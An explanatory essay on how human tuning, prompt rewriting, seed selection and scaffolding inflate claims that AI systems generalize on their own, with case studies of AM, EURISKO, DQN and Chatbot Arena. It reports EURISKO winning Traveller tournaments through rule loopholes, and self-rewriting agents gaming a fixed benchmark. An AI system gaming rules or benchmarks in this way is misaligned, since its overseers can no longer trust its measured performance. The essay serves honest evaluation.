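# Hidden human adaptation in claims that AI systems generalize autonomously

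## What it means to say that a system generalizes on its own

AI developers and researchers often report that a system handled new tasks by itself. People use these reports to estimate which jobs software can take over and whether a model could do something dangerous without human direction. In many cases, people had already adapted the system to those tasks by adjusting its settings, rewriting its instructions, picking its best run or building tools around it, and the published account left out some or all of that work. How much the omission matters depends on what "new" and "by itself" mean.

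Suppose a company builds an agent, a program in which a language model takes actions on a computer step by step, and tests it on fifty office tasks that do not appear in the model's training data. With the first prompt (the model's written instructions), the agent completes twelve. The builders read the logs of the failures and find that the agent confuses American and European dates and stops at the first error message, so they add a line to the prompt about each problem. After forty versions of the prompt, the agent completes forty-one of the fifty tasks, and the company announces an agent that "solves new tasks by itself". No one intervened during the final run, and the tasks were absent from the training data, but the builders had revised the prompt using the agent's failures on those same fifty tasks.

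### New to whom

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. Chollet noticed that this definition doesn't specify who must not have encountered them. He calls generalization system-centric if the situation only has to be new to the system, and developer-aware if it also has to be new to the system's developers.

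Chollet gives the example of an engineer who looks through sample images and writes fixed rules for classifying them. The program learns nothing and so has never "seen" any image, which means that its performance on those samples would count as generalization by the system-centric standard. That is too generous, since the engineer saw them all. A fair test needs images that the engineer has not looked at. Chollet adds that the two notions coincide once the developer counts as part of the system. The office example can usefully be read this way, with the forty-one completed tasks as the joint work of an agent and its builders.

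The worry is old. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that answered geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Designers of such tests assume that the test-taker has not practised. Chollet points out that a program's developers can study the puzzles, solve them in the abstract and write the solution into the code, in which case the developers have passed the test. More generally, he argues, experimenters can "buy" almost any level of skill on a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with an unknown task. He therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before.

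Autonomy is a separate property. A system is autonomous on a task to the extent that it completes the task without further human intervention, including in situations its makers did not plan for. The office agent meets the first part of this definition in its final run but does badly on the second, because its builders had by then planned for nearly every obstacle in the fifty tasks.

### Where people come in

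Human adaptation is any change that people make to a system, its inputs or its reported runs in response to how it performs on the tasks in question. It is hidden when the report on the system leaves it out. Human adaptation takes four main forms.

People can tune a system's hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose and the system does not learn, such as how fast a network adjusts itself in training or how many steps an agent may take before it has to stop. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the one that scores best. The practice is ordinary, and *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) reports that the field jokingly calls it "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the method by which networks learn. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known vision and language systems,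 including Google's language model BERT, whose developers chose settings on the same labelled examples on which they then reported results. Often they had little choice, because the benchmark's organisers withheld the labels of the official test set.

They can rewrite the prompt, as in the office example. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers a researcher who tried fifteen wordings before settling on one. She argues that this is often a legitimate part of designing a study but still bears on the evidence, since the researcher may have kept that wording because it produced the expected pattern. The published paper usually doesn't mention the other fourteen.

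People can choose which of a system's runs to report. Most AI systems make random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed, so the same system can score differently under different seeds. Fregonara and colleagues cite a test of up to 10,000 seeds on two image benchmarks. The typical spread was small, but unusually good and bad seeds were easy to find. Reporting only the best run raises the reported score without improving the system, and the score rises further with more runs.

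Finally, they can build a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. A programmer who sees an agent lose track of its files might add a search tool, or a notebook that the model rereads at every step. If the agent formats its answers badly, the programmer might add a check that rejects them and makes it try again. This kind of adaptation is the hardest to judge from outside, because it looks like normal engineering and mostly is. A search tool helps with thousands of tasks, but a programmer who makes it return only the three folders the test uses has done part of the test for the agent.

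### Ceiling claims and unaided claims

The company's score of forty-one is good evidence for one statement and poor evidence for another.

A ceiling claim describes what a system can do with the best human preparation, so forty rounds of prompt work are appropriate for testing it. If the question is whether a model could help a criminal, the evaluators should try hard to get the most out of it, because the criminal will. An unaided claim describes what the system does when nobody has prepared it for the task. The same forty rounds weaken the company's claim if it is of this kind, because each round put a little of the builders' knowledge of the fifty tasks into the prompt.

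"Unaided" means that nobody adapted the system to the tasks it is being tested on, even though people built the system itself. The company could support an unaided claim in two ways. It could cite the twelve tasks that the agent completed with the first prompt, provided that the builders wrote that prompt without studying the tasks. Or it could run the fortieth prompt once on fifty new tasks that no builder has read. Researchers call these held-out tasks, while development tasks are those that people may look at during tuning. Suppose the agent completes twenty-two of the held-out tasks. If the two sets are about equally hard, then of the twenty-nine tasks that the agent gained through prompt work, about ten reflect advice that carries over to new tasks and about nineteen reflect advice that helped only on the original fifty.

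Even the score of twenty-two is unaided only for a limited range of tasks. If the fresh tasks come from the same simulated office, with the same software and date formats, the agent has shown what Chollet calls local generalization, or robustness, which means coping with new cases of a known kind. His next degree, broad generalization, covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the creators could not have foreseen. If the office agent did equally well in a hospital's records department, that would be some evidence of broad generalization.

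The ceiling claim has a milder weakness. The builders kept the version that scored highest, but fifty tasks is a small sample and agents vary from run to run, so luck probably raised its score a little. They should run it again before quoting the number. The true ceiling may also be higher, since forty-one is only the best that these builders managed in forty attempts.

### The lesson from psychology

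Experimental psychologists faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when they found that many published results did not hold up. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time without a real effect. A researcher who runs one fixed test for a nonexistent effect should therefore get a false positive about one time in twenty.

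Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, calculated how often false positives occur when the test is not fixed in advance. They simulated common choices a researcher might make, running each scenario 15,000 times on random data with no effect in it, normally with twenty observations in each of two groups. Measuring two related outcomes and reporting whichever of them (or their average) is significant gives a false positive 9.5% of the time. Testing after twenty people per group, and adding ten more per group if the result is not significant, gives 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to account for participants' gender gives 11.7%, and running three conditions with the option of dropping one gives 12.6%. Combining the first two choices raises the rate to 14.4%, adding the third raises it to 30.9%, and adding the fourth raises it to 60.7%.

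They called such choices researcher degrees of freedom and ran a real experiment to show their effect. Their first write-up reported that twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth (p = .040). Everything in the write-up was true, but it omitted that there had been thirty-four students and a third song, and that the students had also answered questions about diners, Canadian quarterbacks and many other things. It also omitted that the experimenters had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, and that the effect was not significant (p = .33) without adjusting for the age of the students' fathers.

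Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith can have the same problem as one who tries everything and reports what works, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They write this as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, T the test and φ the set of choices about what to exclude, combine and compare. The choices depend on the data, even though the researcher computes only one test. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain it by saying that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis would feel like the only sensible one to the person doing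 it.

This describes the office builders better than calling them cheats does. They saw the agent make a mistake about dates and added a sensible line about dates to the prompt. If it had made a mistake about currencies, they would have added a line about currencies. They never compared forty prompts and kept the best one. No single step feels like selection, and a developer can honestly deny having searched for a good score, but the prompt still depends on those fifty tasks.

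When new data are easy to collect, Gelman and Loken's preferred remedy is to explore freely and then repeat the study once under a fixed plan. They describe three psychologists who did this with their own finding on political attitudes and perception. The first study found a large, statistically significant effect. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but its result was not significant (p = .59).

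*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the same exercise on a large scale. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 published studies, using the original materials where they could get them and analysis plans registered in advance. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but in only 36% of the replications. If the original effects had been real and as large as published, the team would have expected about 89 of the 97 positive findings to replicate. The average effect in the replications was half as large as in the originals. A more recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 164 papers from a wider set of fields and found a somewhat higher replication rate, 49.3%.

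These figures reflect more than forking paths. Journals' preference for positive results also inflates published effects, and the Open Science Collaboration warned that a failed replication does not prove the original finding false. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) measures the effect of analysts' choices more directly. At least five analysts separately reanalysed the original data behind each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow margin, but 74% reached the same conclusion. So the analyst's choices change the numbers considerably, and change the conclusion in a minority of cases. That is still a serious problem, but a much milder one than the 61% from the simulation might suggest.

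### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

The pilot study is the closest match to prompt iteration. Hullman and colleagues observe that psychologists who adjust their stimuli and instructions after each pilot may drift towards designs that exaggerate the effect, which they call a form of procedural overfitting. In machine learning, a system overfits when it learns accidental features of its examples along with the pattern. The builders' line about dates may be an example of overfitting.

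The office agent's result differs from a false positive in psychology, which is noise, because the agent did complete forty-one tasks. It is unclear whose knowledge produced that success and whether it extends to other tasks. The psychologists' error rates are therefore no basis for concluding that a similar share of AI results is false.

The larger difference is that machine learning has long had a safeguard that psychology lacked. Researchers train a system on one set of examples, adjust it on a second, the validation set, and measure it on a third, the test set, which plays the part of a ready-made replication. It does so only while nobody tunes on it, and Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when people do. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried thirty random configurations, picked one winner by its validation score and another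 by its test score, and compared the two winners on the test set. The difference,

Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test),

where A is accuracy, D_test the test set and λ the winning configuration, cannot be negative. It was reliably above zero on every benchmark, but small next to other sources of chance such as how the data happened to be split. Often both rules picked the same model. When every model had the same privilege, the rankings barely moved. The unfairness arises when only some developers tune on the test set, and there they cite a case in which a single model, deliberately tuned that way, climbed into the top ranks of a family of drug-property leaderboards.

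Other evidence on ordinary benchmarks is also fairly reassuring. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy dropped by 3% to 15%, but the better models still scored higher, and most of the drop seems to have come from small differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews several explanations, and Arora and Zhang's is the most useful here. They gauge overfitting by how much information a knowledgeable person who has never seen the test set would need to rebuild the model. A learning rate is a single number, so it can carry little information about the test set.

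That argument is much less reassuring for agents. Forty rounds of revision can add pages of advice to a prompt, and the builders who wrote that advice had read full logs of each failure rather than a single benchmark score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that even scores on several criteria can make a benchmark harder to reuse safely. The number of test examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, and simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks produced winners that did not come first on held-out data. Automating the revisions does not remove the problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that rewrote themselves against a fixed benchmark adopted changes that were not real improvements, and then did worse in use.

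Many claims about agents also come with no test set. Vaccaro makes this point about behavioural experiments on AI agents, where the experiment is itself the evaluation and there is nothing to hold out. A psychologist has to recruit and pay every extra participant, which somewhat limits how many versions of an experiment they can try, while another run of an agent takes seconds and costs pennies. A public demonstration similarly has only one task, and the builders have usually watched the agent attempt it many times before anyone else does.

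## AM and EURISKO, the discovery programs of 1976 to 1984

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote two programs that people still cite as early examples of machines making discoveries on their own. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, explored elementary mathematics. Its successor, EURISKO, designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat was fairly open about his own part in these results, though some later retellings leave it out.

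### How AM worked

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) describes each concept as a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations, estimated worth and so on. Most slots started empty, and all the program did was pick a slot and try to fill it. It kept these tasks on an agenda, ranked by the reasons for doing them. AM took the top task, looked up the heuristics that applied to it and carried them out. Lenat supplied 243 of these heuristics, which are rules of thumb with a condition and an action. Some filled slots, some added tasks to the agenda, and some created new concepts with empty slots of their own.

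In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) traces how this led to numbers. AM looked for examples of equal sets by comparing random pairs, and found hardly any. Under one heuristic, a test that fails more than 90% of the time is worth loosening. Another heuristic loosens a test by deleting part of its definition, and one result was "has the same length as", a forerunner of number. AM went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. A further heuristic was to examine the inputs that give a function its most extreme outputs. Applied to divisors, this picks out numbers with very few of them, including the primes, which have exactly two.

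In its longest run, which took one hour of processor time, AM defined about two hundred new concepts. Lenat judged about half of them reasonable, for instance because people already knew them or because AM had found an interesting regularity in them. AM conjectured that every whole number above one breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It proved nothing, and Lenat wrote that it found no mathematics new to mankind "purely on its own". Its concepts then got worse, and came to include things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile that draws on interviews with Lenat.

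Lenat knew number theory and may have written it into AM's heuristics. His thesis suggests collecting heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries, including the primes, and writing a new rule whenever one is needed. This is close to Chollet's complaint about ANALOGY. Lenat accepted that the heuristics must in some sense encode what AM found, but he said that he had not encoded it consciously and that almost all the discoveries were unexpected. His surprise is decent evidence that he did not plant the answers, but weaker evidence against the problem Gelman and Loken describe, which can arise without anyone planting answers.

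Lenat also varied AM's settings and found that it withstood many kinds of "de-tuning", so its results probably did not depend on finely chosen numbers. In another experiment, he gave AM a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, which made geometry something like a held-out subject. The thesis describes AM as almost as productive there as in its original subject. Six years later, however, Lenat reported that AM soon began to thrash in geometry too, and that adding heuristics written specially for geometry only delayed the collapse.

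### What the thesis left out

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* that AI researchers build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory the programs contain, which leaves others no reliable basis for further work. They used AM as their example, searching Lenat's thesis and its printed list of rules for inconsistencies in the description of the program. Lenat's reply, drafted in October 1982, settles the facts on most of their points.

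Several criticisms concerned where AM stored its rules. Lenat's thesis presented heuristics as belonging to particular concepts and slots, and the critics asked how this worked for the rules that suggest new tasks. Lenat answered that he had kept those rules in one big list, and that AM ran all of them whenever the priority of its top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. He had moved them around from month to month. He agreed that the rules for judging interest should have been stored differently, and that some headings in the printed list did not match where the program kept the rules.

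Some of the printed rules also looked incomplete or impossible to run. A few had conditions beginning "after trying to...", which the program could check only if it kept a record of what other rules had done. Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules in order, kept a detailed trace, and then ran them again. For other rules, he had cut conditions from the printed list to avoid repeating section headings, as the critics had guessed.

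The thesis listed 243 rules, but AM's code had about 150, some of them very big, because Lenat had often combined three rules that worked together into one when he coded them. He thought the critics had misread him here, since he had meant only that some of the rules were complicated, not the control program.

The most important criticism was that the passages on how AM wrote and altered small programs in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, were obscure. Lenat had called some of the code involved "hacks". He replied that the word referred to knowledge about writing Lisp, not mathematics, but also that these obscure parts were central to why AM worked. The thesis therefore described AM's mathematical rules of thumb at length but poorly explained what Lenat regarded as a fundamental source of the program's power.

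Lenat admitted to "some sloppiness", but thought it could not have been too bad if the critics had worked out the right answers. He strongly agreed with their lesson about reporting, but wished they had used someone else's program to make the point. Bobrow (1981) had made a similar criticism in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, a letter telling Lenat that one of his drafts read like a funding proposal and that the advertising obscured the results.

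None of this shows that Lenat steered AM towards the primes, but any steering would be in the rules, and he conceded that he had not described them in enough detail.

### Why small changes to Lisp produced mathematics

Lenat at first credited the heuristics with AM's success and blamed its decline on the lack of new ones. He built EURISKO to invent heuristics as well as concepts. This proved much harder than he expected, and the difficulty changed his view of AM. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown give the choice of representation a crucial role.

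AM stored its concepts as short Lisp functions. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so many mathematical ideas are very short when written in it. Leaving aside what happens when a list runs out, the test for whether two lists are equal is roughly

equal(x, y) = equal(first(x), first(y)) and equal(rest(x), rest(y)).

Deleting the condition before the "and" leaves a test that is true whenever both lists run out together, so it checks whether they have the same length. Deleting the condition after it leaves a test that only compares first elements. Both results are meaningful, though the second is dull. AM could therefore make fairly crude changes to its functions and still produce sensible mathematics quite often. Part of that success was due to the people who had designed Lisp and chosen to write set theory in it.

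When Lenat applied the same kinds of changes to heuristics written in Lisp, the new rules were almost always useless and often worse than useless. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the second program, describes the remedy, a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots so that small changes again produced meaningful rules. Lenat had built by hand the match between form and meaning that AM had got from Lisp by luck.

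This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody had tested it properly. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors (heuristics, then representation, then a lack of common-sense knowledge) and complained that people still did not understand why AM worked after more than ten years. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space so full of interesting mathematics that brute force would have done nearly as well. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had some evidence for this. He applied a set of operators exhaustively and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without altering the internal form of the starting concepts. If Dietterich was right, Lenat and Brown credited the wrong thing, but AM's judgement would still not deserve the credit, because a person had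 chosen the operators.

Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because it lacked follow-up studies. That seems a little harsh on Lenat, who at least kept asking why his program had stopped working. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, thought this made him somewhat unusual in a field where researchers usually dropped a project after a handful of examples.

### EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

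In the Trillion Credit Squadron version of the game Traveller, each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The designs largely decide the battles. Lenat entered 146 concepts into EURISKO by hand, each about half a page of text, to cover the weapons, the kinds of damage and how a battle runs. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to the fleets most human entrants brought.

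EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote general rules that would have favoured the winning design and used them to guide further changes. Over many battles, the fleet shifted towards large numbers of small, slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons.

The program ran overnight. Each morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, weeded out heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". The 1982 paper gives a total of roughly 500 hours, which comes to about forty reviews, the same as the number of prompt versions the office agent's builders made. But Lenat had never played Traveller, so he had little knowledge of winning fleets to pass on. He describes catching errors that EURISKO would have taken very long to correct alone,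 which suggests that much of his contribution was to save the program time.

At the 1981 tournament, EURISKO's side had 96 ships. In a typical battle, the enemy started with about twenty ships and had one left after four exchanges of fire, while EURISKO's side still had 46. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that he could leave one tiny, practically unhittable ship in front, withdraw and repair all the others, and restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent surrendered without fighting. EURISKO had come across the value of such a ship when a lifeboat survived a simulated battle, but Lenat lists the restart trick among the ideas he credits to both the program and humans.

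The organisers then changed the rules, and Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before the 1982 event. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless. EURISKO's more general heuristics still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones, and a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won again. This is the best evidence that the program had learned something that carried over to new conditions, though only within the same game. In his account of the second win, Lenat gives no separate figure for his own work.

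The findings that carried over were also narrow. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game's rules and few if any insights into naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat also attributed the program's apparent power to a way of writing rules particularly well suited to Traveller ship design.

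It would help to know how a simpler program would have done. The game's designers had tried linear programming, a standard optimisation method, but it failed, producing a fleet of about twenty giant ships. Lenat thought random search hopeless, and a single ship has around 10^50 possible designs, given some fifty parameters with about ten values each. But a program that makes small changes and keeps the winner does not search at random, and Lenat reports no trial of such a program without the heuristics. He also reports no trial of EURISKO without the morning reviews.

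### Sixty-forty

The best-known statement about EURISKO is Lenat's own, that credit for the win was "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO". He wrote this in 1982, straight after describing the morning reviews, and repeated it almost word for word in 1983. Johnson quoted it in 1984. Lenat gives no calculation, and the split stayed the same although the first version came after one tournament and about 500 hours of computing, and the second after two tournaments and 1,300 hours. It looks like a rough acknowledgement rather than a measurement.

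It is hard to see what Lenat's 60/40 split could have measured. He adds in the same sentence that neither party could have won alone. If so, removing either one would have lost the tournament, and by that measure each is responsible for 100% of the win. The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint credit, averages what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. Whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds the win, so each gets half. A 60/40 split requires counting something else, and the result depends heavily on what is counted. EURISKO used nearly all the computing time and, according to the 1983 paper, produced all the innovative designs. Lenat supplied the 146 concepts and the starting fleet, and decided which heuristics to discard. A 2025 estimate that an AI system did 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign also depends on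 how work is measured.

The percentage still has some value as a disclosure, because it shows that Lenat, who knew the work best, did not regard it as unaided. Readers would have learned far more from a list of the heuristics he deleted each morning and his reasons. Some mathematicians now publish comparable records of their exchanges with AI systems.

Without such a list, the software is the best remaining evidence. Lenat had said that he kept no copy of either program, but in November 2023, after his death, a programmer found both in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame announced the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, which says the programs made their discoveries "autonomously" and does not mention the morning reviews. Another user, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system, apparently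 with almost no changes to the code. Neither source reports that a rerun has reproduced a discovery or a winning fleet. The archive also holds files related to Traveller, so someone may eventually be able to rerun the fleet design without adjusting the heuristics each morning.

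## Choosing the best run: random seeds in game-playing agents and private model versions before Llama 4

Lenat discarded and rewarded heuristics between overnight runs. People can also leave a system alone while it works and choose afterwards which runs to report. In best-of-k selection, they try k runs or versions and publish only the highest score. Choosing the highest score requires no knowledge of the task. Some researchers training game-playing and robot-control agents in the 2010s reported their results this way. The issue returned in 2025, when Meta tested many private versions of its language models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

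### One algorithm for dozens of Atari games

DQN (deep Q-network) is a program from the London company DeepMind that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, from the screen image and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that bring more reward, here points. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to seven games "with no adjustment of the architecture or learning algorithm". It beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, wrote that DQN worked "out of the box" on all of them. It outscored earlier machine-learning methods on 43 games and exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than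 half of the 49.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games but kept the learning rule, network design and hyperparameters the same. The claim is therefore about a learning method, and how impressive it is depends on whether the settings work for games that nobody used to choose them.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, tested whether its methods generalized by tuning them on five games and then measuring them on fifty others, drawn at random from a list of 123. DeepMind used a similar but looser procedure. According to the *Nature* paper, its researchers chose the hyperparameters through an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and then held them fixed. The other 44 games were thus close to held-out tasks, so the 2015 claim of generality holds up fairly well. The 2013 claim is weaker,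 because the seven games behind it included all five of the games used in that search.

The 2013 paper also discloses one exception, for Space Invaders. DQN normally looked at every fourth frame, but the game's lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to it, so the researchers had it look at every third frame instead. By 2015 they had a better fix that removed the flicker in every game by merging each frame with the one before it. Although they had noticed the problem in one game, this kind of adaptation carries over to new tasks.

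Later users of the benchmark were less consistent. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some researchers chose hyperparameters using the whole set of games, and others chose them separately for each game. They also pointed out that the simulated console had no randomness, so an agent could score highly by memorising a sequence of button presses. They proposed "sticky actions", where the console sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one.

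DQN's published scores involved some selection too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the systems whose developers reported the highest score reached at any point in training. An agent's score goes up and down as it learns, so the peak is partly luck. The error bars on DeepMind's 2015 chart show the spread over thirty test games played by a trained agent, so they don't show how a second agent, trained with another seed, would have done.

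### How much the seed matters

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured the effect of random seeds on simulated robots. They used a standard algorithm, TRPO, to train a two-legged "half-cheetah" to run ten times, with identical settings but a different seed each time. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test found a significant difference between them (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). This shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but not how often they do, because it is only one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

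Still, a researcher who ran five seeds of an old method and five of a "new" one could have published that difference as progress. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer, theirs included. Some researchers had also reported only their best few runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, warns that people who select seeds can create a multiple-comparisons problem without knowing it, much as the psychologists did with their forking paths.

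Like the random seed, the choice of implementation could change a result unnoticed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the half-cheetah, all with the same default network, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Researchers could therefore have made a new method look better by choosing the lowest-scoring implementation as the baseline.

Agarwal and colleagues examined how such choices affected rankings. Most researchers in the field used between three and ten runs, partly because of the computing required. Five runs on fifty Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. The team chose a benchmark that needs less computing, with only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, and trained five published algorithms 100 times each. They then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

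Medians from a handful of runs varied so much that the published order of two of the algorithms may have been wrong. Researchers would have needed about 50 to 100 runs to compare medians reliably on this benchmark.

In another case, selection reversed the ranking of two algorithms. CURL's developers used a scoring method that involved taking a maximum, and CURL appeared to beat the older DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one. In their own runs of both algorithms, scored by a single method, DER did much better than CURL.

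They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On a set of robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On a benchmark of procedurally generated games, several methods published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of outperforming earlier ones on a randomly chosen task. Large gains hold up under this kind of scrutiny, but the small gains from one paper to the next are much less certain.

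Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This mean needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision, and a few extreme scores distort it less than they distort an ordinary average. Agarwal and colleagues also reject the idea that everyone should use the same fixed seeds, since those seeds might suit some algorithms better than others.

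### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Their advice has caught on, at least in form. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, uses five seeds and the interquartile mean with intervals, and calls this the "community accepted way". *MLToolBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning work, reports all three training seeds and states that its developers chose no seed or checkpoint by test score. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tells students that "a single lucky seed is not evidence".

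The number of runs has not risen much. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, a researcher needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

seeds for each method, where σ is the standard deviation from seed to seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts σ at about five percentage points. On that figure, a five-point gain takes 16 seeds, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. Almost nobody runs 99. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of a claimed advantage for agents with memory, the three seeds of the pilot study could have supported only a gap of about 20 points.

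Three seeds can be enough if runs agree closely. In *MLToolBench*, the main method led by five points on unfamiliar tasks, with a standard deviation of one point. But all its runs began from the same partly trained model, which leaves out some of the variation, and three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. In *CRAX*, another 2026 benchmark, three seeds were too few to rank the methods. The average margin of error was about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

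Even a good confidence interval around an algorithm's average score can hide how often the algorithm fails, which is what a user most needs to know. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. Adding more runs would narrow the interval without making the algorithm fail less often.

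Language models have the same problem when they answer questions, because they normally choose their words partly at random. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small models on mathematics tests with twenty seeds each. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. One popular test had only thirty questions, so each answer was worth 3.3 percentage points, yet researchers often reported just one run. Many gains that others had credited to reinforcement learning were no larger than the variation in the starting model's scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

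### How much the best of k overstates

There is a simple formula for the effect of choosing the best score. Suppose that k versions are equally good, with a true score of μ, and that each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The score of version i is

Xᵢ = μ + sZᵢ,

where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The best score is then μ plus s times the largest of the Z values. All k values fall below z with probability Φ(z)ᵏ, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest value, kΦ(z)ᵏ⁻¹φ(z), where φ is the normal density. So the expected maximum is

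E[max Xᵢ] = μ + s·mₖ, with mₖ = ∫ z·kΦ(z)ᵏ⁻¹φ(z) dz.

The integral is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions, and going from ten to 27 adds less than going from two to five.

If a leaderboard's ratings have a 95% interval of ±22 points, their standard error s is about 11. A developer who submits one version gets the right rating on average, but one who submits five equally good versions and publishes the highest-rated one can expect a rating 13 points too high. The expected error rises to 17 points with ten versions and 22 points with 27.

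The formula assumes that the versions' errors are independent and that scores are normally distributed. If the versions share some of their noise, for instance because the same few voters judge them all, selecting the best one raises the score less. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). Scores may also be far from normal. Tanaka and Mahmood found that only about 32% of their score distributions were consistent with a normal curve. For an agent that scores 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, the formula predicts an average best-of-five score of 1.23, which is impossible. The correct average is just under 1, because at least one of five runs almost always succeeds.

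It also fails if people use each result to design the next version, as the office agent's builders did, because the versions are not independent tries. If some versions really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is genuine, a point that became central to the argument about Chatbot Arena.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model leads another by d points, voters should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, a difference few users would notice. But on a crowded leaderboard, such a lead can move a model up several places, and by 2025 developers were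 advertising their rankings.

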